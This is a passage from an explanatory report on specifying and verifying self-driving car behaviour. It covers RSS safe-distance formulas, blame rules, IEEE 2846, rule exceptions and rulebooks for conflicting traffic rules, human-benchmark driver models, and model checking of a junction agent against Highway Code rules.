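3. The front car brakes at *b_max*, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect, and stops after *v_f²/(2·b_max)*.
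4. The rear car must come to rest behind the front car, so the gap at the start must be at least

*v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)*,

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once the front car is the slower of the two it stays slower, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b_max* = 8 m/s².

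| Part of the formula | *b_min* = 4 m/s² | *b_min* = 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled while reacting, at constant speed | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Added by accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 120.1 m | 60.1 m |
| Less the front car's braking distance | −56.25 m | −56.25 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **79 m** | **19 m** |

The speeds, road, formula and proof are the same in both columns. Only the promised braking of the rear car differs, which accounts for the 60-metre difference. The claim that a car "keeps a provably safe distance" therefore means little until someone discloses the parameters, which are policy choices. A reaction time of one second, for instance, would raise the 79 metres to 103.

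The 19-metre gap also requires precise braking. In a line of traffic, the ego vehicle must brake at *b_min* or more because of the car ahead, and at *b_max* or less because of the car behind. If both are 8 m/s², it must brake at exactly 8 m/s².

The average gap that human drivers leave falls between the minimum gaps in the two columns. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports an average following gap on highways of 1.42 seconds, which is 43 metres at 30 m/s. If the rule's robustness is defined as the actual gap minus the minimum gap, the average driver fails by more than 36 metres under the first set of parameters and passes by more than 23 metres under the second.

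One way to choose the parameters is to match a rule that people already accept. German drivers learn to leave half their speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 metres at 108 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which builds test scenarios on the RSS distance, sets *b_min* at 6 m/s² to match this rule. With the paper's other values, the formula gives 53 metres.

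### The proper response

Under RSS, a car is at fault if it fails to make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response when the gap becomes too small. The small gap alone is not a fault, since another driver may have caused it. For the first *t* seconds after the gap becomes too small, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b_min* or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The front car must also not brake harder than *b_max*.

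The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions covers the time from one safe moment to the next. A car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes too small, the proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without contact, because the formula allows for that case. The same reasoning then applies from that point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote this proof by hand, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) later checked a version of it with a theorem prover.

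When many cars are nearby, the planner calculates its response to each one separately and applies the strictest. This is quick to compute, but it works only because the rules never require opposite actions. If RSS also required a car to speed up when tailgated, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Lane changes, junctions and hidden road users

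The minimum distance between cars side by side is calculated in the same way. It must leave a small margin between them if both accelerate sideways towards each other during the reaction time and then brake sideways. With the sideways limits from the ISO 34502 work (1.5 m/s² for accelerating and for braking, and 0.6 seconds to react), two cars driving exactly parallel need about 1.1 metres plus the margin. If one is drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 2.6 metres plus the margin.

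Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines the response. Suppose two cars are level in neighbouring lanes and one starts to move across. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so that car must stop moving across. If a car comes up too fast behind another in its own lane, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, so the rear car must brake. This rule distinguishes a reckless cut-in from tailgating. If the driver cutting in carries on, the other car must still brake or swerve, as long as it can do so without breaching its duties to anyone else.

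At junctions, a car on the minor road must normally be able to stop before it enters the major one. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. A car without priority may pull out in front of one that has it, as long as the other car can brake in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this crucial in dense traffic. Under the British test's marking guide, however, candidates should not make other vehicles slow down, so a planner could satisfy RSS and still collect faults.

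A car waiting to pull out beside a building cannot rule out a hidden vehicle approaching very fast, and it would never move if it had to allow for one. RSS therefore caps the speed that a hidden road user can reasonably be assumed to have, and the car must creep forward slowly enough to cope with anything under the cap. RSS also limits how pedestrians are assumed to move. Someone standing in a residential street might set off in any direction, but if she is assumed to react within half a second and to speed up and stop at 2 m/s², she needs only 50 centimetres of clear space on every side.

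### Causing a crash and being in one

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that the ego vehicle will never cause an accident, rather than that it will never be in one. No manoeuvre can guarantee that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway won't be hit, and a car that avoided all such positions would have to stay parked. They hold a road user responsible for a collision if that road user did not make the proper response, and they prove that there would be no collisions if everyone made it.

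*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) adds a sensible test for any such scheme. The scheme must never assign blame to those who follow it, and it must assign blame to at least one party in every accident. Without the second condition, a scheme that prevented no accidents could pass by assigning no blame.

RSS does not always assign blame for a crash, as its inventors acknowledge. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car at a safe distance when that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary one, and the ego vehicle hits the stationary car. The ego vehicle did nothing wrong, because under RSS it may assume that the car ahead is also keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash. In the worked example, the ego vehicle is 79 metres behind the car that swerves and needs 135 metres to stop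 at 4 m/s², or 75 metres in an emergency stop at 8 m/s². If the gap were 19 metres, even the emergency stop would be far too long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that nobody could drive normally on a motorway while assuming that every car ahead conceals a stationary one.

Blame under RSS can also look unfair. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points to cases in which a vehicle benefits other road users by departing from the proper response. A driver might, for instance, avoid hitting a child by swerving more sharply than the sideways limit allows. If she then hits another car, she is responsible under RSS, though a court might well excuse her.

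All these guarantees depend on other road users staying within the assumed limits. If the car ahead hits a boulder, it will decelerate at far more than *b_max*, and the proof no longer applies.

### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the parameters involve a trade-off. A higher *b_max* covers more of what drivers might do, but it makes the car drive more timidly. If the front car could stop instantly, the 79 metres would become 135. They want regulators to settle on reasonable values. This seems right because, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes, the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. Meanwhile, engineers have had to choose their own values, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of its RSS software documentation, describes its values as suggestions.

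Data could narrow the choice of parameter values. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes an Arizona project to derive them from recordings of ordinary American driving. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting traffic, estimates acceleration and braking limits from surrounding vehicles' recent movements. But a car's recent movements rarely include its hardest braking, which *b_max* has to cover. Ordinary driving may also be a poor standard to copy. Esterle and colleagues found that German drivers were closer than the formal safe distance about 8% of the time, and that roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

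A related complaint is that in dense traffic other drivers will move into a 79-metre gap, and the car will have to drop back each time. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the distance formulas as intentionally conservative. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) argues, as the original paper did, that RSS should permit agile driving, because overly defensive cars would block the road. Robots can react faster and brake better than people, so their parameters can be less conservative. To follow at the average human gap of 43 metres, the car in the example would need a guaranteed braking rate of about 5.7 m/s². That is hard braking, but the car would need it only when the car in front was making an emergency stop, so the guarantee seems reasonable on a dry, level road.

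### Ice, hills and imperfect sensors

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how the formula works on roads that are not dry and level. Their criticism is more credible because Intel, which then owned Mobileye, employed one of them and paid for the research. Braking depends on the tyres' grip, and a car in a bend is already using some of that grip to turn. Worn or overheated brakes weaken braking further. On a steep descent of one in ten, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 1 m/s², which would lengthen the 79-metre gap to about 111 metres.

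Ice can require a much longer gap. Koopman and colleagues calculate that cars travelling at 25 m/s need a gap of about 40 metres when both have good grip, but 695 metres when only the rear car is on ice. Grip can differ this much on a single stretch of road if the front car brakes in a cleared tyre track and the car behind is slightly to one side of it. A car that always left enough room for this would be impractical on a summer's day.

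Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small "micro-ODDs", such as flat, dry motorway or a bridge in near-freezing weather. Each has its own braking limits, minimum gap and proof, and the car switches between them as conditions change. The researchers concede that it remains uncertain whether the car has chosen the right one. The division simplifies the proofs, but it leaves the hardest judgement, how slippery the road is at that spot, to software that the proofs don't cover. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) points out that underestimating the front car's grip is dangerous because it makes the calculated gap too small. Overestimating the self-driving car's own grip has the same effect.

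Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car, perhaps a heavy lorry, brakes at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the rear car would stop much sooner. But the rear car closes in by almost two metres before its better brakes take effect, so it would hit the lorry if it started any closer than that. The original proof is still valid, because it assumed that the front car brakes harder, but a self-driving car with excellent brakes will often follow vehicles that brake less hard. The corrected formula also accounts for the gap at the moment when the two speeds match.

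The formula assumes that speeds and distances are known. In the worked example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated gap nearly four metres too short. Roohi and colleagues rewrote part of RSS so that cars act on slightly out-of-date observations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensors separately, aiming to avoid both missing a danger and braking hard for one that doesn't exist. They propose three independent sensing systems that decide by majority. If each fails about once in 100,000 hours and the failures are nearly independent, two will fail together about once in a billion hours, and engineers can test each system on around 100,000 hours of data.

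That independence matters a great deal. If just one camera failure in a hundred coincided with a lidar failure (lidar measures distance with lasers), the two would fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred times too often. Mobileye's researchers argue that cameras and lidar fail differently in bad weather, with cameras missing objects and lidar detecting objects that aren't there. That is plausible for fog and snow, but the argument doesn't cover every possible shared cause of failure.

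### IEEE 2846

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard on assumptions of this kind, IEEE 2846. It applies to any safety model for an ADS, not only RSS. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), the standard lists what a model must assume about other road users in common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. When the ego vehicle is following a car, its model must include a limit on how hard that car will brake. If there is also a vehicle behind, the model needs limits on that vehicle's acceleration, braking and reaction time. These are largely the parameters of RSS.

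The standard calls behaviour reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It sets no pass mark for any situation and leaves the numerical limits open. The overview found only two relevant figures in existing regulations. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let a car assume that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using the German figure as *b_max* increases the 79-metre gap to 90 metres. IEEE also excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope, and warns that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

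IEEE has since added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, which explains how to choose and justify values for the assumptions, and an amendment, 2846a-2025, which covers lane changes and more types of road user. According to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft of the amendment was on sale and formal publication was due that summer. The working group's eight voting members included Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye. It planned a workshop in July to consider new projects. IEEE lists the 2022 standard as active and lists no current projects for the group.

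## What should a specification say where rules are vague or conflict?

Suppose a self-driving car's specification requires it never to hit anything, never to cross a solid line, and to keep making progress towards its destination. On most roads the car can meet all three requirements, but not when a broken-down van blocks its lane, with a solid centre line on one side and a kerb on the other. A planner that accepts only plans meeting every requirement will find none. A runtime monitor will report a violation whatever the car does, so its reports don't distinguish a sensible response from a dangerous one. Deleting the progress requirement would remove the conflict, but then, as with the right turn, the car could comply by waiting forever.

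*An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) discusses almost the same scene in France, for a small driverless vehicle called a CyCab. The traffic code forbids overtaking there, but a human driver might wait a while, check that the opposite lane is empty, and cross the line anyway. The aim was to give the vehicle enough reasoning ability to do the same, so that an overly strict reading of the rules would not leave it stuck.

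### Writing exceptions into the rules

Sometimes the law itself resolves the conflict. Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to cross a solid white line on their side of the road, but lets them cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. An engineer could add this exception to an STL formula as an extra condition, but each further exception makes the formula harder to read and to compare with the statute.

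Defeasible deontic logic keeps the general rule and its exceptions apart. "Deontic" means that the logic has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. "Defeasible" means that contrary information can defeat a rule's conclusion. For the van, an engineer would write two rules and say which prevails:

1. If the centre line is solid, the driver must not cross it.
2. If the centre line is solid, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear, the driver may cross it.
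3. Where both rules apply, the second prevails.

Given only that the line is solid, the program concludes that the car must not cross. Once the sensors detect the van and the empty lane, the second rule applies too, and the conclusion changes. This could not happen in ordinary logic, where a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. If an oncoming car then appears, the second rule no longer applies and the prohibition returns. Without the third line, the program would reach neither conclusion when both rules apply, because the logic is designed never to derive a contradiction.

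Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues applied this logic to Queensland's overtaking rules in work published in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). They broke each rule into basic statements, such as "the driver is overtaking the vehicle on its left", joined these into if-then rules and attached the deontic operators. Their logic can also express a compensating duty, which arises when a driver breaches another duty. For example, a car that has wrongly crossed the line could have a duty to return at once. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Bhuiyan simulated overtaking scenarios to test whether the system could correctly determine if overtaking was safe. Exceptions are also useful in monitoring. Manas and colleagues describe a framework of base rules and layered exceptions that lets a monitor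 report whether a violation was justified.

A duty can also become impossible to fulfil. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) examines the first rule of RSS, which is most obviously formalised as a duty to ensure that the car hits nobody from behind. If a collision becomes unavoidable through no fault of the car, this duty still applies, even though no controller could meet it. The paper proposes instead that the car ought not to *deliberately* ensure such a collision. In this logic, an agent ensures an outcome deliberately only if the outcome could have been different, so an unavoidable collision does not breach the new duty. The paper also finds that the RSS rule on right of way, under which drivers may only be given it and never take it, needs an added requirement that somebody be given it. Otherwise, traffic comes to a standstill.

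Exceptions suit cases that lawmakers or engineers have foreseen, but nobody can foresee every combination of van, cyclist, ambulance and road works. Where the law has no exception, as in the French example, an engineer who adds one is in effect amending the law. The duty that disappears when a crash becomes unavoidable also leaves a gap, because the specification then needs another way to make the car brake and reduce the severity of the crash.

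### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a car will sometimes have to break rules. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described a simplified version of the method its cars used. In a rulebook, a rule is a function that scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. The rulebook arranges the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher rule.

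How a specification scores violations affects what the car does once it has broken a rule. If the score for a 45 km/h speed limit is 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has briefly exceeded the limit gains nothing by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the greatest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still has a reason to brake.

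If every rule has its own rank, two plans are compared on the highest-ranked rule where they differ, just as two words are alphabetised by the first letter where they differ. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order. A planner that picks the best plan in this order breaks a lower rule only to avoid breaking a higher one.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, work through an example with a broken-down vehicle. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. These are three of their plans, with higher numbers for worse violations:

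| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on into the van | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |
| Stay in the lane behind it | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Pass it and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first plan loses on its collision score. The other two tie on collision, so the car chooses the one that makes more progress and passes the van. The lane rule still has some effect. Two further plans pass the van just as well but do not return to the lane, and they lose to the third plan on the lane score alone. If an oncoming car made passing dangerous, passing would score 1 for collision and the car would wait.

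The combined score turns the three comparisons into one. Each level of lane violation counts 1, each level of lost progress counts 4 and a collision counts 32. Lane violations have at most three levels and lost progress has six, so together they total at most 27. This means no amount of delay can outweigh a collision, and a planner only has to find the plan with the lowest total.

Whole-number levels also stop tiny differences from deciding the comparison. With raw measurements, a plan that scored 3.005 on one rule would beat a plan that scored 3.006, even if it did fifty times worse on the next rule down. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h can count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h. But somebody has to set the bands, and doing so can reverse the order of two plans. Halder and colleagues also replace ordinary STL robustness,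 which depends only on the worst moment, with a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. Under the ordinary measure, a car that returned promptly to its lane could score the same as one that never did.

Neither order of progress and lane-keeping is right for both the stationary van and a slow tractor. The car passes the van only because progress ranks above lane-keeping, and with the order reversed it would wait until the van moved. But with progress ranked higher, the car would also cross a solid line to overtake the tractor if it gained enough progress. The right choice depends on why the car is making no progress, which the Highway Code accounts for with its exception for stationary vehicles. In their larger experiments, Halder and colleagues used twelve ranked specifications, with lane-keeping sixth and keeping to the schedule last. Taken literally, that order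 would leave the car behind the van however late it was running.

They tested the twelve specifications in simulation. In one scene, the car wanted to turn left at a busy junction while an ambulance approached from behind. It moved aside for the ambulance, returned to its lane and planned to cross, then braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front. They also compared their combined score with the standard method on 1,750 scenes from a public collection. The standard method optimises one rule at a time and must preserve each result while working on the next. It found no plan in 51.3% of the scenes and took 4.9 seconds on average where it succeeded. The combined score took 0.38 seconds and produced plans of almost the same quality. This is a large improvement but still too slow, even on a powerful workstation, because the simulated car was supposed to make a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

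Strict ranking can also give odd results when every option is bad. Censi and colleagues consider a car that cannot stop before an obstacle and would hit an oncoming vehicle if it swerved. Their ranking puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That is defensible here, but because lower rules only break ties, the same ranking would make the car accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault in order to avoid a slight one that was its own.

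A rulebook need not rank everything. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can pass an obstacle by squeezing past within its lane or by crossing the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane-keeping, either manoeuvre is acceptable. Ideally, they say, national regulations would set the main priorities after public debate, and developers would settle the rest. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, count more than 10³⁵ possible orders for their 19 rules, too many to settle rule by rule, so they sort the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. They expect the ranking to vary. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road, and for a car with weak brakes, keeping its distance should carry more weight.

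### Separating rules from judgement

The layer that Fisher and colleagues reserve for justified exceptions is one of three in their description of an autonomous system:

- **Reactions.** This layer controls the vehicle from moment to moment, like an autopilot.
- **Rules.** This layer follows explicit rules, such as the traffic code, in normal situations.
- **Principles.** This layer deals with situations where no rule applies or where breaking one may be right. Its principles are general and often ranked, like a pilot's airmanship.

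When the car meets the van, the reactions layer stops it at a suitable distance. If the rules layer finds no lawful way past, the principles layer checks whether crossing the line is justified and safe. Engineers can then require strict compliance from the rules layer and assess the principles layer in other ways.

The separation also makes it easier to find out why a car broke a rule. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it is mistaken about the limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The two cars might leave identical traces, but for a licensing authority the first has a defect, while the second may have driven well. Avoiding an accident may still not be a legal defence. Fisher and colleagues report that German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, on the argument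 that drivers may not endanger one person to save another.

The framework leaves room for judgement but provides no method for it, so engineers still have to decide what goes in the principles layer. A rulebook is an obvious candidate. Halder and colleagues' planning sequence works in much this way. An ordinary planner first looks for a plan that satisfies every specification. If it fails, a second component may try to repair the plan. The ranking comes into use only if both fail. Halder and colleagues add that a safety operator or an automatic check should approve any deliberate violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre, a prepared plan that at least avoids a collision.

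The three methods work fairly well together. Engineers can encode the exceptions that the law states, use a ranking for conflicts that nobody foresaw, and record whether an exception or the ranking justified each violation. That record would be far more useful to an examiner than a count of broken rules.

### Asking people what is reasonable

One way to find a measurable meaning for flexible terms such as "reasonable" is to ask people. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues showed 65 experienced North American drivers pairs of simulated videos in which a self-driving car handled the same scene in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes. The driving was deliberately bad, with an average of four broken rules per video, because the researchers wanted to know which violations people minded most.

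More than nine out of ten viewers made the same choice on 763 of the pairs, but on 180 they split 60 to 40 or closer. Helou and colleagues then tested a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the data. It gave no ranking for 118 pairs and matched the viewers' overall verdict on 78.9% of the rest. The median viewer matched that verdict 84.1% of the time, so the rulebook did almost as well as a typical viewer. Chang and colleagues later reached about 81% on the same data with their own rulebook and about 86% with a separate ranking for each scene, but they had chosen those rankings to fit the data.

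In one of the remaining disagreements, several pedestrians came close to the car, and the rulebook favoured changing lanes to give them more room. Most viewers preferred the car to hold its course, because it was the pedestrians who had come close and others would find an abrupt manoeuvre hard to predict. The viewers seem to have considered who was responsible, a factor missing from the rulebook.

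This is decent but limited evidence about priorities. The scenes had sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and viewers cannot easily judge speed or comfort from a simulation. A more basic limitation is that people only compared two drives, so their answers show which drive was better but not whether either was good enough to pass a test.

### Simulating a careful and competent driver

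British law requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who researched public perceptions for the Department for Transport, report a lack of understanding of this benchmark and recommend further work on how to communicate it.

United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, makes a similar phrase measurable. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver who tries to minimise the risks. The regulation describes two computer models of such a driver, and engineers simulate a dangerous scene with a model driving. If the model avoids a collision, the collision was preventable and the automated system should avoid it too. If the model crashes, a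 crash by the system does not count against it in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², and another car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s more slowly. The model driver closes 10 metres while reacting and about 7 more while braking, so it can avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 17 metres. With a half-second reaction time, about 12 metres would be enough. A collision after a cut-in at 15 metres would therefore be preventable with the half-second reaction time but not with the one-second time, so the chosen reaction time is effectively part of the pass mark.

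Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared the regulation's two models with people in real near-crashes. One model tended to brake later than the people had, and crashed in a few cases where they had avoided a collision. The other braked much earlier. So one model was arguably not competent enough and the other too careful, although both were supposed to represent the same driver. How the scene is described also matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) runs the driver models on recorded traffic scenes and on the same scenes reduced to a few parameters, to examine whether the simplification is sound.

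These models mainly measure how well a driver responds once a danger has appeared. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts a benchmark driver who is always attentive and never tired with Koopman's idea of a careful driver, who adapts to the surroundings. It discusses a Waymo crash in Santa Monica during a chaotic school drop-off, with double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children in view. Under Koopman's approach, the car's reaction time matters less than whether it was already going slowly enough.

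A short calculation supports Koopman. Suppose a child runs out 10 metres ahead and both vehicles brake at 7 m/s². A self-driving car travelling at 9 m/s (20 mph) that reacts in half a second needs 10.3 metres to stop, so it hits the child. A person driving at 6 m/s who takes a full second to react needs 8.6 metres and stops in time. A simulation that started both drivers at 9 m/s would favour the car for its faster reaction and leave out the lower speed that let the person avoid the crash.

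### A score for careful and competent driving

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, want to measure more than collision avoidance. Their simplest example is a car that parks across two bays. This endangers nobody, but people would not consider it competent driving.

One proposal is a large grid for each type of scenario, such as parking or driving on a motorway. The rows are the tasks the car has to do. The columns are ten characteristics of a good driver: awareness, discernment, adaptability, patience, anticipation, caution, roadmanship, responsiveness, communication and coordination. Each cell contains measurements with thresholds. For instance, if a member of the public is directing traffic after a collision, the time the car takes to notice and respond would count towards awareness and responsiveness.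 The results feed into a score for each task and then an overall score, which regulators could use before and after approval. All the measurements come from what the car detects and how it moves, so the same test works for any software design.

The proposal covers much of what a human examiner looks for, but Reddy and colleagues report no experiments and set no numerical thresholds. They would derive the thresholds from data on "optimal driving", but someone must first decide whose driving is optimal. They also leave open how to combine the measurements. In a simple average, a high score for patience could offset a dangerous turn. The British driving test prevents this by failing a candidate for a single serious fault, and an overall score would need a similar safeguard.

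### Who chooses the numbers?

One objection to these measurements is that lawmakers often choose vague words deliberately. A court applying the word "careful" can consider circumstances that nobody predicted. If a threshold replaces the word, whoever sets it decides the matter in advance, and that person may be an engineer at the company that wants the permit.

Turning a vague rule into a formula involves choices that are easy to overlook. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns Rule 126 of the Highway Code, on stopping distances, into a formula that multiplies a basic distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If fog called for a factor of 1.5 and a wet road for a factor of 2, a car in fog on a wet road would keep twice the basic distance. It would keep three times the basic distance if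 the factors were multiplied together. The Highway Code has no rule for choosing between these methods. Definitions that look equivalent can also give different verdicts. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs of videos.

The usual reply is that every self-driving car on the road already contains such choices. A planner has to accept some gaps and refuse others. If it is a neural network trained on human driving, engineers may never have set a minimum gap, but the network still has a boundary somewhere. Writing the thresholds down lets other people examine them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists all 25 rules of a research planner, with their thresholds. Readers can see that a single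 "strictness" setting of 1.25 tightens many of them, that giving way to traffic with priority is on the same level as a limit on jerky acceleration, and that the rules on indicators and lane choice are placeholders that the car can never break. Because the list is public, a regulator could object to all three.

Numbers are unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that engineers should choose them. One driver's idea of a reasonable gap affects one car, while a constant in a fleet's software applies at every junction that thousands of cars pass through. That is a good reason for public authorities to set, or at least approve, the most important thresholds.

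The law could also treat the thresholds as presumptions, much like the general rules in defeasible logic. If a car broke one, the company could show that there was a good reason, as with the van. An authority could also show that a car was careless even though it met every threshold, for example because it passed a school at drop-off time at a speed that would have been fine at midnight.

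## What can be proved about a car's planning software before it drives?

Once somebody has fixed the thresholds, engineers can try to prove that a planner keeps to them in every situation its model allows, before the car goes near a public road. This is easiest when the planner consists of explicit rules or equations. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends that form for a safety-critical system's high-level decisions for this reason, and would leave learned components to jobs such as recognising objects, where good rules are hard to write. (Neural networks that make driving decisions need other methods.)

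Engineers have two main ways to prove things about a car's planning software before it drives. In model checking, a program searches every state that a model of the software can reach. In theorem proving, people and software together build a logical argument that can cover infinitely many speeds and distances.

### Searching every path through a junction

Suppose that a self-driving car is waiting to cross a main road, on which one other vehicle has priority. A very small model of this scene divides time into steps. At each step the car is looking, ready, in the junction or past it, and the other vehicle is away, near or crossing. That makes 12 combinations. Two rules govern how they move:

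- A car that is looking becomes ready if the other vehicle is away, and otherwise keeps looking. A ready car enters the junction, and one step later it is past.
- A vehicle that is away may stay away or come near. A vehicle that is near crosses at the next step, and after that it is away again.

The requirement is that the car must never be in the junction while the other vehicle is crossing. The model checker starts with every combination in which the car is looking, and lists what can follow:

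| Step | New combinations (car / other vehicle) |
|---|---|
| Start | looking / away; looking / near; looking / crossing |
| 1 | ready / away; ready / near |
| 2 | in the junction / away; in the junction / near; **in the junction / crossing** |

The last entry breaks the requirement, so the checker returns the path that led to it as a counterexample:

1. The car is looking, and the other vehicle is away.
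2. The car is ready, but the other vehicle has come near.
3. The car enters although the other vehicle has priority, and the two meet in the junction.

The software acted on an observation that was one step old. One repair is to make a ready car look again and enter only if the other vehicle is still away. Otherwise, it goes back to looking. The checker now finds ten combinations, none of which breaks the requirement. There are no others to find, so this proves that the modelled car never breaks the requirement, however long it drives.

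The proof holds only if a vehicle that is away needs at least two steps to reach the junction. A fast motorcycle that needed only one could arrive at the same moment as the car, and the counterexample would return. This assumption is a cruder form of the condition for the right turn, *d/v > T + m*.

A model checker can also test whether the car ever gets across. In the repaired model, the car may wait forever, because the other vehicle, which stands for a stream of traffic, can repeatedly come near when the car becomes ready, cross, and be away again just as the car starts looking. Engineers can rule out this loop by assuming that the traffic eventually stays away for two steps in a row. The checker will then prove that the car crosses, though at some junctions in the rush hour the traffic may not leave such a gap for a long time.

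### An agent that follows the Highway Code

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, checked a larger junction model against three rules of the British Highway Code, which tell drivers to watch for other road users and wait for a safe gap (rule 170), stop at a stop sign (rule 171) and give way to traffic on the main road (rule 172). The component they checked was an agent, a program that chooses actions according to its beliefs and goals. For example, when the agent wants to enter a junction and believes it has reached one, one of its plans makes it check the sign and watch for road users.

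They first modelled the design as five small state machines with clocks, one each for the car, the junction, the sign, the road users and the gap in traffic. The model checker UPPAAL confirmed 18 properties, including that the car never enters the junction while a road user is crossing. No check took longer than a hundredth of a second, even with three road users.

A program can contain errors even when its design is correct, so they also checked the program. They used program model checking, in which a tool called AJPF runs the agent's code and goes back to try every outcome of each random event, such as whether a road user appears. AJPF confirmed 12 more properties in six to ten seconds each, after exploring about 700 states. The paper reports no faults in either the design or the program.

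These results cover less than they seem to. One of the 12 properties is that whenever the agent enters the junction, it *believes* that there is a safe gap and no road user. A car whose cameras missed a cyclist could hit her and still satisfy that property. The "safe gap" is a yes or no that the simulated junction supplies at random, not based on any distance or speed. The model also contains no speed for the car, so when the agent sees a stop sign, it adds "stopped" to its beliefs without slowing down.

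The property about crossing road users is stronger because it concerns what is actually in the junction. But it can hold only because nobody in the model steps out between the car's last look and its entry. The first car in the small example failed because someone did step out in that interval.

Alves and colleagues list a single agent, no speed or trajectory, no collision avoidance and a small grid among their limitations. They also had to invent time limits, such as a wait of one to five time units, because the Highway Code has none. They proved that the agent takes its decisions in the right order. This is a narrow part of good driving, but an examiner would like to know it and often can't. Unlike a recording of a learner's car, the agent's log shows when the agent looked and which rule it was applying.

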